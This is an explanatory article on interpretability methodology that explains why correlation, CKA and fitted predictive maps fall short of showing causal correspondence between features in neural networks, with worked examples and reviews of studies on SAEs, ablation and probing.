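# Testing whether two neural features correspond causally: why correlation, CKA and predictive transfer are not enough

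## Stating a correspondence claim so that it can be tested

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, from the previous layer's list, and each position in the list is a neuron. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, look for quantities in the activations that track something recognisable, such as whether a text is in French. They often report that one quantity "corresponds to" another in a later layer, in the same network when it processes a different language, or in a different network. This phrase covers several claims of different strength, which need different evidence.

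### Features and sparse autoencoders

A feature is any quantity that a researcher reads from a network's activations. The simplest is a single neuron, but neurons make poor units of analysis because many respond to several unrelated concepts, a problem that *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) traces to work from the 1980s. A feature can therefore also be a direction (a weighted sum of all the neurons in a layer) or a subspace (a set of directions taken together). *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature in purely geometric terms and treats its meaning to a human reader as a separate empirical question.

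A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies many candidate features at once. It is a small second network that rewrites an activation vector *a* as a sum of learned directions:

a ≈ h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + b

The encoder computes the coefficients h₁, h₂, …, which are never negative and mostly zero on any one input. The decoder holds the directions d₁, d₂, … and the fixed offset b. Training rewards close reconstruction and penalises using many or large coefficients. A latent is a coefficient together with its direction. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of how multilingual models settle on an output language, uses SAEs with roughly 10,000 to 100,000 latents, of which only hundreds are active at a time. Researchers hope that each latent responds to one interpretable condition, and they check this by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

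Two limits of SAEs matter for matching. First, an SAE never reconstructs activations exactly, and edits to its latents cannot change the part it misses. Second, the training objective does not determine a unique set of latents, because many sparse decompositions reconstruct the same activations about equally well. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) cites earlier findings that identically trained SAEs learn different latents, and that one SAE may split among several latents what another represents with one. A latent in one SAE may therefore have no single counterpart in another.

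### Why researchers match features, and in which settings

Working out what a latent responds to takes effort, and a reliable match would let researchers reuse its label in a new model. Matches could also help carry over findings. If removing a certain feature from a small model stops it from refusing harmful requests, the developers of a larger model will want to know whether theirs contains a counterpart. Researchers also compare a model before and after fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) to see which features remain. A wrong match is harmful in all these cases because it attaches a label or a safety finding to a feature with a different function.

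The source is the feature the claim starts from, and the target is the feature that the source supposedly matches. The possible experiments depend on where the two features are.

The two features may sit in different layers of one network, with the source in the earlier layer. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) train sparse features at each intermediate layer to predict those of the next layer. Across eight language models, they obtain closer correspondence between adjacent layers than comparable methods do. Because the source comes before the target, the target's value may depend on it. A researcher can test this by ablating the source, that is, removing its information while the network runs, and checking whether the target changes. Kaneko and colleagues use ablation as evidence in addition to their correspondence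 scores.

Source and target may instead belong to one network in two contexts, such as English and French. The weights are the same, but the English sentence and its French translation go through the network in two separate runs. Ablating a feature during the English run leaves every activation of the French run exactly as it was. (If both sentences stand in one prompt there is only one run, and a source in the English part may well lie upstream of a target in the French part. That experiment belongs with the first setting.)

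The features may also belong to two separate networks, as in *SharedSAE* (2026), which concerns a single dictionary of features across language models. No computation leads from one network to the other, so ablating the source feature cannot change the target feature, however well the two match. An unchanged target is therefore not evidence against the correspondence.

Only the first setting allows the direct test. In the other two, the causal claim must be either that source and target have matching effects, each on the output of its own run or network, or that a value computed from the source can replace the target's own value and have the same effect.

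### Three grades of claim

The weakest claim is that source and target vary together, so that over many inputs one tends to be high when the other is high. Correlation measures this for single features, and indices such as CKA do something similar for whole representations. The second claim is that the source predicts the target, meaning that a map fitted on some inputs recovers the target from the source on new inputs. The third is that intervening on one has the effect the correspondence implies.

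The third claim requires notation from causal statistics. Let *s* be the source and *t* the target. The expression do(s = 0) means that the researcher runs the network as usual, overwrites *s* with zero at the point where the network computes it, and lets the rest of the computation proceed from there. Geiger and colleagues call this a hard intervention, meaning that a constant replaces the mechanism that normally sets the variable. This differs from selecting inputs on which *s* happened to be zero, because those inputs may differ from the rest in many other ways, any of which could account for the value of *t*. The distribution of *t* is written P(t | s = 0) under selection and P(t | do(s = 0)) under intervention, and the two can differ greatly.

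Joshi and colleagues build on computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy, which sorts questions into three rungs. The first concerns association (does A correlate with B?), the second intervention (does changing A change B?), and the third counterfactuals (for this particular input, would changing A have changed B?). They hold that evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one.

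Under this rule, prediction and correlation are both on the first rung, although prediction is the stronger result for some purposes. A map that recovers the target with 99% accuracy on new inputs is still based only on observing the two features, so better accuracy or more data will not move it to the second rung.

### Perfect correlation without influence

For example, suppose two networks each take a number *x* as input. In the first, the source feature s and the target feature t both depend directly on the input, with s = x and t = 2x. In the second, the target depends on the source, with s = x and t = 2s.

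| Input x | s, both networks | t, both networks | t under do(s = 0), first network | t under do(s = 0), second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Without an intervention, the two networks are indistinguishable. In both, *s* and *t* correlate perfectly, and the map t = 2s makes no errors. Setting *s* to zero distinguishes them, because *t* keeps its value in the first network but falls to zero in the second. The first network's input is a confounder, a common cause that makes two quantities move together although neither affects the other.

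Confounding of this sort is normal in real comparisons. Two language models that process the same text share an input, and each will probably have features that track sentence length, topic or the presence of digits. These features will correlate across the models whether or not either model uses them. Matched translations have the same problem, because a sentence and its translation share much more than the meaning under study.

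Suppose that *s* and *t* are in separate networks A and B that share the input *x*. The last two columns of the table are then useless, because do(s = 0) in A cannot change *t* in B. Let Δ_A(x) be the change in A's output on input *x* under do(s = 0), and let Δ_B(x) be the change in B's output under do(t = 0). The correspondence claim is instead that the effects Δ_A and Δ_B are similar across inputs. If B computes *t* but does not use it, Δ_B is zero everywhere and the claim fails, even if *s* and *t* have a correlation of 1. The comparison also needs an output measure that both networks share, such as the probability of the correct answer, because the raw outputs of two language models with different vocabularies cannot be compared directly.

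Two maps that predict a brain response about equally well can single out neurons with very different roles in a network. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) show this in *Representation with a Capital 'r'*, in an experiment that illustrates the difference between information a system merely encodes and information it uses. They fitted two linear maps from one layer of AlexNet, an image-classification network, to the average response of one person's fusiform face area, a brain region that responds strongly to faces. One map used ridge regression, which spreads weight over many neurons, and the other used lasso regression with only positive weights, which concentrates weight on a few. The maps predicted responses to 1,000 held-out images about equally well. For each map, the researchers then silenced the 1% of neurons with the largest weights and recorded the network's loss of accuracy in each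 of 1,000 image categories. The two patterns of loss correlated at only 0.149. Part of this difference may come from the method, since the top 1% of neurons probably carries a smaller share of the ridge map's weight than of the lasso map's. The experiment also cannot show which map is the better guide to the brain, because the researchers did not intervene on the brain.

Correlation still has a use, which Suvorikova and colleagues make precise for SAEs trained on the same layer of the same network. They record how the output changes when they remove a latent's contribution, and define the causal similarity of two latents as the cosine between their output changes, taken over all inputs. If the rest of the network is linear, this quantity is a product:

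causal similarity = co-activation × cosine of the two directions after the rest of the network has transformed them

Co-activation is a form of correlation that runs from 0 to 1. In a linear network, two latents can have a co-activation of 1 and a causal similarity of 0 if the later layers map their directions to outputs at right angles. A co-activation of 0.3, however, caps their causal similarity at 0.3. Low co-activation can therefore count against a match, but high co-activation is not enough to establish one. Real networks are nonlinear, so the exact cap applies only to an approximation for small changes, and it uses co-activation weighted by each latent's influence on the output.

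### Necessary and sufficient

An intervention can show whether a feature is sufficient for a behaviour, meaning that setting it to a suitable value brings the behaviour about, and whether it is necessary, meaning that the behaviour does not occur without it. A feature can be one without being the other. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever feature *s* or feature *r* is active. Switching on *s* produces a refusal, so *s* is sufficient. Switching off *s* changes nothing as long as *r* is active, so *s* is not necessary. If refusal required both features, *s* would be necessary but not sufficient.

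Joshi and colleagues describe inferring necessity from sufficiency as a recurring error. An experimenter changes a set of components, sees the behaviour change, and calls the set "the mechanism", although changing other sets might have had the same effect. They recommend testing in both directions, as Heimersheim and Nanda proposed in 2024, by restoring the component in a damaged run and damaging it in an intact one. Both directions matter for a correspondence claim because two networks may share a feature that is sufficient in each, while only one of them has a backup for it. Ablating the feature would then have a large effect in the network without the backup and almost none in the other.

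Joshi and colleagues place necessity, in the strict sense, on the third rung because it concerns what would have happened on one particular input, which can't be determined without a model of what stays fixed. This may be more demanding than the practice requires. A network without random elements gives the same result each time, so a researcher can rerun the same input with the feature set to zero and see what changes. The rerun doesn't show whether another form of removal, such as replacing the feature with its average value, would give the same answer, or whether the result extends to other inputs. An ablation can support the claim that a feature is necessary on the inputs tested, under the form of removal used.

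Even then, as Geiger and colleagues note, ablation tests whether a model uses a concept, not how it uses it. Two features may both be necessary for correct answers but contribute in different ways, so the pattern of effects across many inputs is more informative than the average drop in accuracy.

### Wording the claim

Researchers often word published claims more strongly than their methods allow. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and compared the rung of each method with the rung that the wording implied. The wording implied a higher rung in 53.5% of the 185 claims that they could score. This figure is rough, because a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the main classifications under human oversight, and seven models that repeated the exercise under a fixed procedure gave estimates from 34% to 66%. The scores also depend heavily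 on how single verbs are classified. The study's codebook puts "encodes" on the third rung, but the paper's closing checklist gives "X encodes Y" as an example of association. The result concerns the wording of claims, and Joshi and colleagues warn against reading it as a sign that the findings are unreliable.

Their checklist is still a good guide to wording. Researchers who follow it state the quantity they measured, the rung of their method and of their claim, the alternatives they have not ruled out, the conditions they varied, and the inputs to which the result applies. "Latent 41 in model A corresponds to latent 907 in model B" includes almost none of this information. A testable version might be: on English sentences that contain a negation, setting latent 41 to zero lowers model A's accuracy on questions about what the sentence denies; setting latent 907 to zero lowers model B's accuracy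 on largely the same questions; and on sentences without a negation, neither change has much effect. Any part of that statement could turn out false, even if the two latents were highly correlated.

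## Measuring similarity with correlation and CKA

Researchers usually find a pair such as latent 41 and latent 907 by running both models on the same inputs, recording the value of every feature on every input, and searching for features whose values rise and fall together.

### Pairing features by correlation

Let sᵢ and tᵢ be the values of a source and a target feature on input i, each with its average over all inputs subtracted. Their correlation is

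r = Σ sᵢtᵢ / √(Σ sᵢ² × Σ tᵢ²)

It runs from −1 to 1 and does not depend on the units of either feature. A researcher who computes r for every source feature with every target feature gets a large table, and then needs a rule for choosing pairs from it. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, describe two rules that Li and colleagues applied to neurons in 2015. A semi-match gives each source feature the target with which it correlates most, even if another source feature already has that partner. A one-to-one match uses each target once and maximises the total correlation. Suppose the table is this:

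| | t₁ | t₂ |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| s₂ | 0.85 | 0.10 |

A semi-match pairs both source features with t₁. A one-to-one match pairs s₁ with t₂ and s₂ with t₁, because that pairing has a higher total similarity (1.65) than the alternative (1.00). The same data therefore give s₁ a different counterpart under each rule. When one SAE splits a latent that another keeps whole, a one-to-one rule also leaves some fragments unmatched or poorly matched.

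Correlations between SAE latents also depend on less data than the number of inputs suggests. If two latents each fire on 10 of 100,000 inputs, always at the same strength, and share five of those inputs, their correlation is about 0.5, but only 15 inputs activate either latent. The best match among tens of thousands of candidates will also correlate to some degree by chance, so its score needs to be compared with the scores of randomly paired latents.

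### Linear CKA

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is the index that Kornblith and colleagues proposed for comparing whole representations. Let X be a table with one row for each of n inputs and one column for each neuron in a layer of the first network. Y has the same inputs as rows and the second network's neurons as columns, and it may have more or fewer columns than X. The researcher first centres both tables by subtracting each column's average. Linear CKA is then

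CKA(X, Y) = ‖Y′X‖²_F / (‖X′X‖_F × ‖Y′Y‖_F)

The prime marks a transposed table, with rows and columns exchanged. The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Each entry of Y′X is, up to a constant, the covariance between one neuron in the second network and one in the first. The numerator therefore adds up the squared covariances of all such pairs, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

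If X and Y have one column each, the formula reduces to r², so CKA adds no information beyond correlation for a single pair of features. For whole layers, CKA gives only one overall score. A CKA of 0.95 between two layers does not determine which feature in one, if any, matches a given feature in the other.

CKA can also be understood in terms of inputs instead of neurons. The matrix XX′ holds the dot product of the first network's activations for every pair of inputs, which measures how similarly the network represents them. CKA is the cosine between this matrix and the corresponding matrix YY′ for the second network, so it is high when both networks represent the same pairs of inputs as similar.

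Rotating or reflecting a representation, or reordering its neurons, does not change these dot products. Multiplying all activations by one constant changes the dot products but not the cosine. Rotation and uniform scaling therefore do not affect CKA, but stretching some directions more than others can change it. Kornblith and colleagues chose this deliberately. They prove that an index unaffected by every invertible linear transformation cannot distinguish representations once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs (and the activations have full rank). They also observe that networks trained from different random starting weights develop similar high-variance directions, so the relative scale of directions holds information worth keeping.

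A drawback of CKA is that high-variance directions dominate the score. Kornblith and colleagues rewrite CKA in terms of principal components, the perpendicular directions along which a representation varies most, next most, and so on. Each pair of components, one from each network, contributes its squared overlap multiplied by both variances. If two directions each have ten times the standard deviation of the others, they have a hundred times the variance, so a match between them counts ten thousand times as much. One extreme input can have a similar influence. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), moving a single input's representation in one of two identical copies can bring their CKA almost to zero without making the classes harder to separate.

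Other similarity indices differ mainly in which transformations of the representations leave the score unchanged. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures how differently each network represents the two inputs in every pair, then correlates the two networks' sets of dissimilarities. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds weighted sums of each network's neurons that correlate as strongly as possible and averages those correlations. Procrustes analysis centres and rescales both representations, rotates one to lie as close as possible to the other, and measures the remaining distance.

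The main evidence for CKA in the original paper is a layer-matching test. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers with the same ten-layer design from different starting weights. For each layer of one network, they checked whether the most similar layer of another was the one in the same position. Linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, against 45.4% for linear regression and 15.1% for the best version of CCA. The gap between the indices was much smaller on Transformers, the design behind current language models. Kornblith and colleagues write that CKA can "identify correspondences" between layers. Matching layers by position is a fair check on whether an index picks up real structure, but it doesn't show how the matching layers affect the output.

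### Two examples where CKA and function disagree

Let u, v, w, a and b be independent random variables with variance 1. Each network below has two hidden neurons, and its output is the second neuron's value. The first neuron varies ten times as widely as the second but does not affect the output.

| | First pair of networks | Second pair of networks |
|---|---|---|
| X | [10u, v] | [10a, v] |
| Y | [10u, w] | [10b, v] |
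| Outputs | v and w, unrelated | v and v, identical |
| Linear CKA | about 0.9999 | about 0.0001 |

In all four representations, the two neurons are uncorrelated and have variances of 100 and 1. Over many inputs, X′X and Y′Y, each divided by n, therefore have 100 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each of these matrices has a norm of √(100² + 1²) = √10,001, so the denominator of CKA is 10,001 in every case.

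In the first pair, the only non-zero entry of Y′X is the variance of 10u, which is 100. The numerator is 100² = 10,000, and CKA is 10,000/10,001. In the second pair, the only non-zero entry is the variance of v, which is 1, and CKA is 1/10,001. This contribution would be hard to detect in a sample of 1,000 inputs, because chance correlation between a and b would typically push the score to around 0.001, roughly ten times what the one feature the networks share contributes.

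Rescaling every neuron to unit variance removes the imbalance, but CKA is then 0.5 for both pairs and cannot distinguish them. The mean squared CCA correlation is also 0.5, since each pair has one perfect match and one complete mismatch. Procrustes analysis is misleading in the same way as CKA without rescaling, giving a small distance for the first pair and almost the largest possible distance for the second. Correlating the second neurons directly gives the right answer in both cases (0 and 1), but choosing those neurons requires knowing that the networks compute their output from them, which takes an intervention to learn in a large network.

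### Information that is present and information that is used

The examples are artificial, but researchers have looked for the same gap in trained networks by damaging them and checking whether the indices detect the damage. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) ranks indices by how well their scores track differences in models' behaviour, and finds that CKA and CCA often do poorly. One of its tests removes principal components from a layer. According to the survey, CKA still indicated high similarity between the original and damaged representations when accuracy had fallen by over 15 percent. CKA's formula would give this result if the removed components had low variance but mattered to the classifier.

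Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024), in *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, ablated groups of units in neural networks and tested how well each similarity index tracked two effects. According to the survey, the networks were image classifiers trained on ImageNet, and the ablated units were neurons in linear layers. The first effect was the change in the network's own performance, and the second was the change in linear decodability, which is how well a linear classifier can recover information from the layer. These effects can differ because the classifier may recover information that later layers don't use.

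Every index tested was more sensitive to decodability than to performance. Procrustes and CKA did better on average than regularised forms of CCA, but their advantage was smaller when the indices were judged against performance. Damaging a layer can affect decodability and performance differently because a decoder fitted to the damaged layer can use whatever units remain, whereas the network's later layers keep the weights they learned before the damage.

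*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) shows that CKA and CCA can both be interpreted as measures of agreement between optimal linear decoders, with a different penalty on the decoders' weights for each index. Under this interpretation, a high CKA is evidence that similar information can be linearly decoded from both layers, but it doesn't show whether the two networks use that information similarly.

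### One function, many representations

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derive exactly how representation and function can differ in two-layer networks with no nonlinearity. An input x produces the hidden representation h = W₁x and then the output W₂h, where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices.

Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, leaves the network's output unchanged on every input but changes its hidden representation from h to Qh. If Q is a rotation, CKA between the old and new representations is 1. If Q stretches one of two independent, equally variable coordinates tenfold, CKA falls to about 0.71, even though the network still computes the same function. Conversely, changing W₂ but not W₁ changes the function but not the hidden representation, so CKA is still 1.

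Braun and colleagues then describe all the weights that solve a given task with the smallest possible error. If the weights only have to fit the training data, or if the overall map W₂W₁ also has to be small, the hidden representation is almost arbitrary, and they call it task-agnostic. On a task that placed items in a hierarchy, they found a perfect solution whose hidden representations, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant. If the two weight matrices have to be as small as possible, or the hidden activations and readout weights together do, the training data fully determine the similarities between inputs in the hidden layer, and the representation is task-specific.

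Braun and colleagues moved networks at random through sets of equally good solutions and tracked the RSA score between them. With task-agnostic solutions, the score fluctuated unpredictably, whether the two networks computed the same function or different ones. The score was stable between task-specific solutions, but comparing the two task-specific types gave imperfect similarity even when the function was the same. The accuracy of a linear map from one hidden layer to the other also depended more on the type of solution than on whether the functions matched. The argument also applies to CKA, which they did not use here, because CKA compares the same dot products between inputs once the activations are centred.

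No full description of this kind is available for nonlinear networks, but they still have this freedom. Braun and colleagues trained a two-layer nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST image collection. They then changed its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images together looked like a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image. Even when they preserved the output exactly, for example by adding neurons that send nothing to the next layer, they could make the hidden-layer similarities between inputs unrelated to the task.

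Ordinary training is unlikely to produce representations as contrived as the elephant example, and Braun and colleagues identify a pressure against arbitrary representations. In linear networks, task-specific solutions tolerate random noise in the weights best. Neither tolerance of noise in the inputs nor good performance on new data favours these solutions. If training favours solutions with small weights, as many theorists believe, similarity scores may be more informative about function than the worst case suggests. Braun and colleagues regard this as a tendency that needs separate justification in each case, and they did not test whether large language models show it.

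### Changing the organisation while the score stays put

In the MNIST experiment above, the researchers changed the representation but kept the predictions the same. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, presented at an ICML workshop on interpretability, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) instead varied how the work was divided among neurons and checked whether the similarity scores changed.

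The researchers trained small image networks on MNIST with an extra training objective that makes neurons with the same preferred digit respond more similarly. Neurons that had responded in a graded way to several digits became selective for one, while accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. With 20 networks in each condition, the researchers measured similarity to the ordinary networks using RSA, CKA and Procrustes analysis. They also used Gromov–Wasserstein similarity, which treats each neuron as a point defined by its responses and measures how well the pattern of distances among one network's neurons matches that of another's.

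| Measure | Ordinary training | Training towards specialists |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes R² | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein similarity | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 0.318 | 0.282 |

None of the differences in the first three rows is statistically significant. This insensitivity is partly built into the indices, since a rotation can turn a population of specialised neurons into one of generalists without changing CKA. So if a researcher finds a neuron for the digit 7 in a specialised network, a CKA of 0.976 with an ordinary network is no reason to expect such a neuron in the ordinary one.

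Bertram and colleagues also compared subsets of the neurons recorded in mouse retina and visual cortex with the full population. RSA and CKA stayed near their maximum with about 5% of the neurons, even when those neurons were chosen at random. Because the scores barely change when 95% of the neurons are missing, they can't be evidence about any particular neuron.

The evidence that the networks differ in function is weaker than the evidence that they differ in organisation. The gap on blurred images is 3.6 percentage points and only just significant. The specialised networks also rely on more class-specific pathways, but the researchers estimated this from gradients and activations and did not ablate the pathways. They acknowledge that their measure of organisation does not identify causal circuits. Their conclusion that the networks have "fundamentally different internal architectures" is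 stronger than these results support. However, the finding that CKA did not detect a large reorganisation of the neurons is solid for this small network.

### What the indices are good for

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) make the best empirical case for CKA in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*. They compared 19 vision models on 20 datasets, mostly using the layer just before the output. They trained a linear readout on each model's activations and measured how much each pair of models' readouts agreed in their predictions and mistakes on held-out images. They then checked whether pairs of models that behaved alike also scored as similar on a similarity index.

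| Index | Correlation with behavioural similarity |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

Linear predictivity is the accuracy with which a fitted linear map predicts one model's activations from another's. Consistent with its low ranking, it hardly separated trained models from untrained ones, while Procrustes separated them very clearly. Bo and colleagues attribute linear predictivity's weak separation to the flexibility of a fitted map, which can reproduce even an untrained network's activations from a trained network's. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) finds a similar order when indices are judged instead by how well they recover known families of models and known regions of the cortex. RSA and CKA were among the best, and linear predictivity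 and CCA were clearly worse.

These results justify preferring CKA to CCA for comparing whole layers, but they are less useful for judging whether a high score implies the same function. Bo and colleagues fitted new readouts to every model, so their behavioural measure is close to what Hayne and colleagues call decodability, which the indices track best. The set also included untrained versions of four models, and the obvious difference between trained and untrained models probably accounts for part of the correlations. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that a different kind of readout could change the results, and that networks can produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms.

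Many questions, however, are about geometry, and CKA is the right tool for them. Kornblith and colleagues used it on a network they had made eight times deeper than a working design, which reduced its accuracy. CKA showed that more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one, which suggested that they added little. A separate check supported this, since classifiers trained on successive layers stopped improving less than halfway through the network. Researchers can also use CKA to choose which layer of a second model to search for a counterpart, which takes much less compute than intervening on every layer.

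*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) concludes from a theoretical argument that representational similarity is sufficient, though not necessary, for functional similarity. This is compatible with the first pair of networks above, which have a CKA of 0.9999 and unrelated outputs. The paper measures functional similarity by whether one network's representation can serve another network through a fitted map, so two networks with identical hidden layers and different readouts would count as similar. Sufficiency also requires that the similarity extend to everything the task needs, and in the first pair the only coordinate that either network reads is in the missing 0.0001. For the same reason, a high CKA between a model's English and French activations does not establish that one can replace the other.

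## Fitting a map from source to target and reading its accuracy

A fitted map predicts the target's value on an input from the source's value on the same input, whereas a similarity index only gives a score. Researchers need this prediction before they can try substituting the source for the target. They also treat the map's accuracy as evidence that the two correspond.

### Collecting pairs and fitting the map

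The researcher runs both networks on matched inputs and records a source activation and a target activation for each. Matching requires care when two language models split text into different tokens, the word pieces they read. One model may read "1989" as one token and another as "198" and "9". *SharedSAE* solves this for four models by extending each model's window of tokens until all the windows spell the same text, then recording the activation at each window's last token. About 93% of the windows needed only one token per model.

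The researcher then divides the pairs into a set for fitting, a set for choosing settings and a held-out set for the final score. All passages from one document belong in the same set, because neighbouring sentences resemble each other and splitting them across sets would inflate the score.

Let X and Y be the centred source and target tables, as for CKA, but limited to the fitting set. Ridge regression finds the table of weights B that minimises

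‖Y − XB‖²_F + λ‖B‖²_F

The first term is the squared prediction error, summed over all inputs and target neurons. The second term penalises large weights, and the researcher chooses its strength, λ, using the second set of pairs. The solution is B = (X′X + λI)⁻¹X′Y, where I is the identity matrix.

The ridge penalty shrinks the map's weights most along low-variance source directions. If the squared values along a principal component of the source add up to q, the penalty multiplies that component's weights by q/(q + λ). With λ = 10, a component with q = 100 keeps 91% of its weight, while one with q = 1 keeps 9%. The fitted map therefore makes little use of low-variance directions, even if the source network depends on them.

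A Procrustes fit instead drops the penalty and requires B to be a rotation or reflection, so the map can't stretch or discard any direction. A small neural network with at least one nonlinear layer can fit relationships that no linear map can.

### What each score rewards

Explained variance compares the map's errors on held-out inputs with the errors from always predicting the average target activation:

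explained variance = 1 − Σ‖tᵢ − t̂ᵢ‖² / Σ‖tᵢ − t̄‖²

Here t̂ᵢ is the prediction for input i and t̄ is the average. A perfect map scores 1, predicting the average scores 0, and a map that does worse than the average scores below 0. High-variance directions dominate this score, as they do CKA. In the earlier example, the two networks have hidden neurons [10u, v] and [10u, w], and each network outputs its second neuron. The best map from the first network to the second predicts 10u exactly but can't predict w, so it explains 100/101 of the variance, or about 99%, even though the networks' outputs are unrelated.

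Retrieval measures whether the map can tell items apart. For each held-out source item, the researcher predicts the target activation and checks whether the most similar of N real target activations belongs to the same item. Chance accuracy is 1/N. If similarity is measured by cosine, the size of the prediction doesn't affect the result. A map whose predictions were all exactly a tenth of the correct centred values would retrieve every item but explain only 19% of the variance. This is one reason retrieval can succeed where injecting the prediction into the target network fails. Retrieval is also easier when the candidates differ in obvious ways, such as topic or length.

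A third score uses a probe, which is a classifier fitted to activations, for example to detect negation. The researcher fits the probe to the target's real activations and then applies it to the mapped source activations. To score well, the map needs to be accurate only along the directions that the probe uses. In a similar test, the researcher measures how well a label describing the source latent predicts when the target latent is active.

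### Accurate maps without a shared role

The shared input that makes features correlate across networks also makes them predictable from one another. If the source layer retains most of the information in the text, a map can recover almost anything the target computes from that text, regardless of how either network uses that information.

Coincidences in the data have a similar effect. Suppose every negated sentence in a collection is long. A source feature for length will then predict a target feature for negation, and held-out sentences from the same collection won't expose the error, because they share the coincidence. Exposing it requires sentences that separate the two attributes, such as short negated ones. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which highly accurate probes had picked up the format of a task instead of the model's mode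 of reasoning.

A flexible map can also compute the target feature on its own. Suppose the source has two independent features a and b, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the target is their product ab. No linear map does better than always predicting the average, because ab is uncorrelated with both a and b. A network with two hidden neurons predicts it perfectly, since ab = |a + b| − 1. But the map is doing the multiplication, which the source network may never do.

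Finally, the source layer may hold information that its own network never uses. Elazar and colleagues tested for this in 2021 with amnesic probing, which removes the information a probe has identified and measures how the model's behaviour changes. Tiwari and colleagues summarise the result as showing that a probe's accuracy for a property need not correlate with the property's importance to the task.

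### Control tasks and the choice of map

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to estimate how much of a probe's accuracy is the probe's own work. Their control task keeps the inputs but changes the labels. Each word in the vocabulary receives a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), for instance, gives every distinct word in its data a random part of speech, so a verb might count as a conjunction throughout. Since these labels have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which label. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

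selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a flexible probe scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control, while a linear probe scores 96% and 71%. Their selectivities are 5 and 25 points. The linear probe is slightly less accurate, but its accuracy is much less likely to come from memorisation. Hewitt and Liang found this pattern in part-of-speech tagging, where linear probes were more selective than multilayer networks of similar accuracy. The multilayer probes were more accurate at predicting the grammatical links between words, a more complex task. Redesigning them raised their selectivity with a fairly small loss of accuracy, although dropout, the most popular way to constrain such probes, often did not help.

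Control tasks are a limited measure of a probe's power. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned parameters can solve them. The table returns a word's label from the training data, or the most common label if the word is new. If 5% of the test words are new and the most common label is wrong for 80% of those, the table scores 1 − 0.05 × 0.8 = 96%. High control accuracy may therefore show little more than that the activations identify the word.

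*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that accuracy on a control task comes from the probe alone. If it did, the probe should do equally well on a model with random weights, so the paper uses such a model as a check. The paper's own prompting-based probe also had the lowest selectivity of those compared, although another of the paper's tests had indicated the opposite.

The same idea applies to maps between networks. The researcher gives each word a random but fixed target vector, fits the same kind of map, and compares its accuracy with that of the original map. Refitting on shuffled pairs is a different control, which tests whether it matters that the pairs match in meaning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes a property. But a selective probe may still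 be reading information that the network does not use.

A linear map is usually the better starting point because it can do less of the target's computation. If it fails, the source may still hold the information in a nonlinear form, so fitting a nonlinear map to the same pairs and reporting both scores helps. Even a linear map is very flexible when the layers are large. A map between two layers of 2,048 neurons has over four million weights, and Bo and colleagues attributed the weak performance of linear predictivity to this kind of flexibility.

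### One dictionary for four language models

*SharedSAE* trains a single dictionary for four models of roughly one billion parameters each (Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3), instead of matching separate SAEs after training. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but latent 500, for example, is meant to represent the same feature in all four. The dictionary has 32,768 latents, of which 128 are active at a time. Each model's code (its list of latent values) is trained to reconstruct the other models' activations as well as that model's own.

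When each model selected its active latents independently, the median correlation between a latent's values in two models was 0.785. For separately trained SAEs, pairing each latent with its best match in another model gave a median of 0.428. On Wikipedia text, which was not in the dictionary's training data, the shared latents still had a median correlation of 0.72.

Decoding one model's code into another's activations explained 74.9% of the variance on average, against 79.9% for a model's own code. The 74.9% figure is somewhat inflated because the conversion rescales the source's code using the magnitude of the target's actual code on the same input. In an earlier, smaller run, replacing this with a fixed scale for each model lowered the score from 60.2% to 54.5%. With the per-input scaling, an 8-epoch version of the dictionary explained 72.6%, and a ridge map between the models' raw activations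 explained 61.0%.

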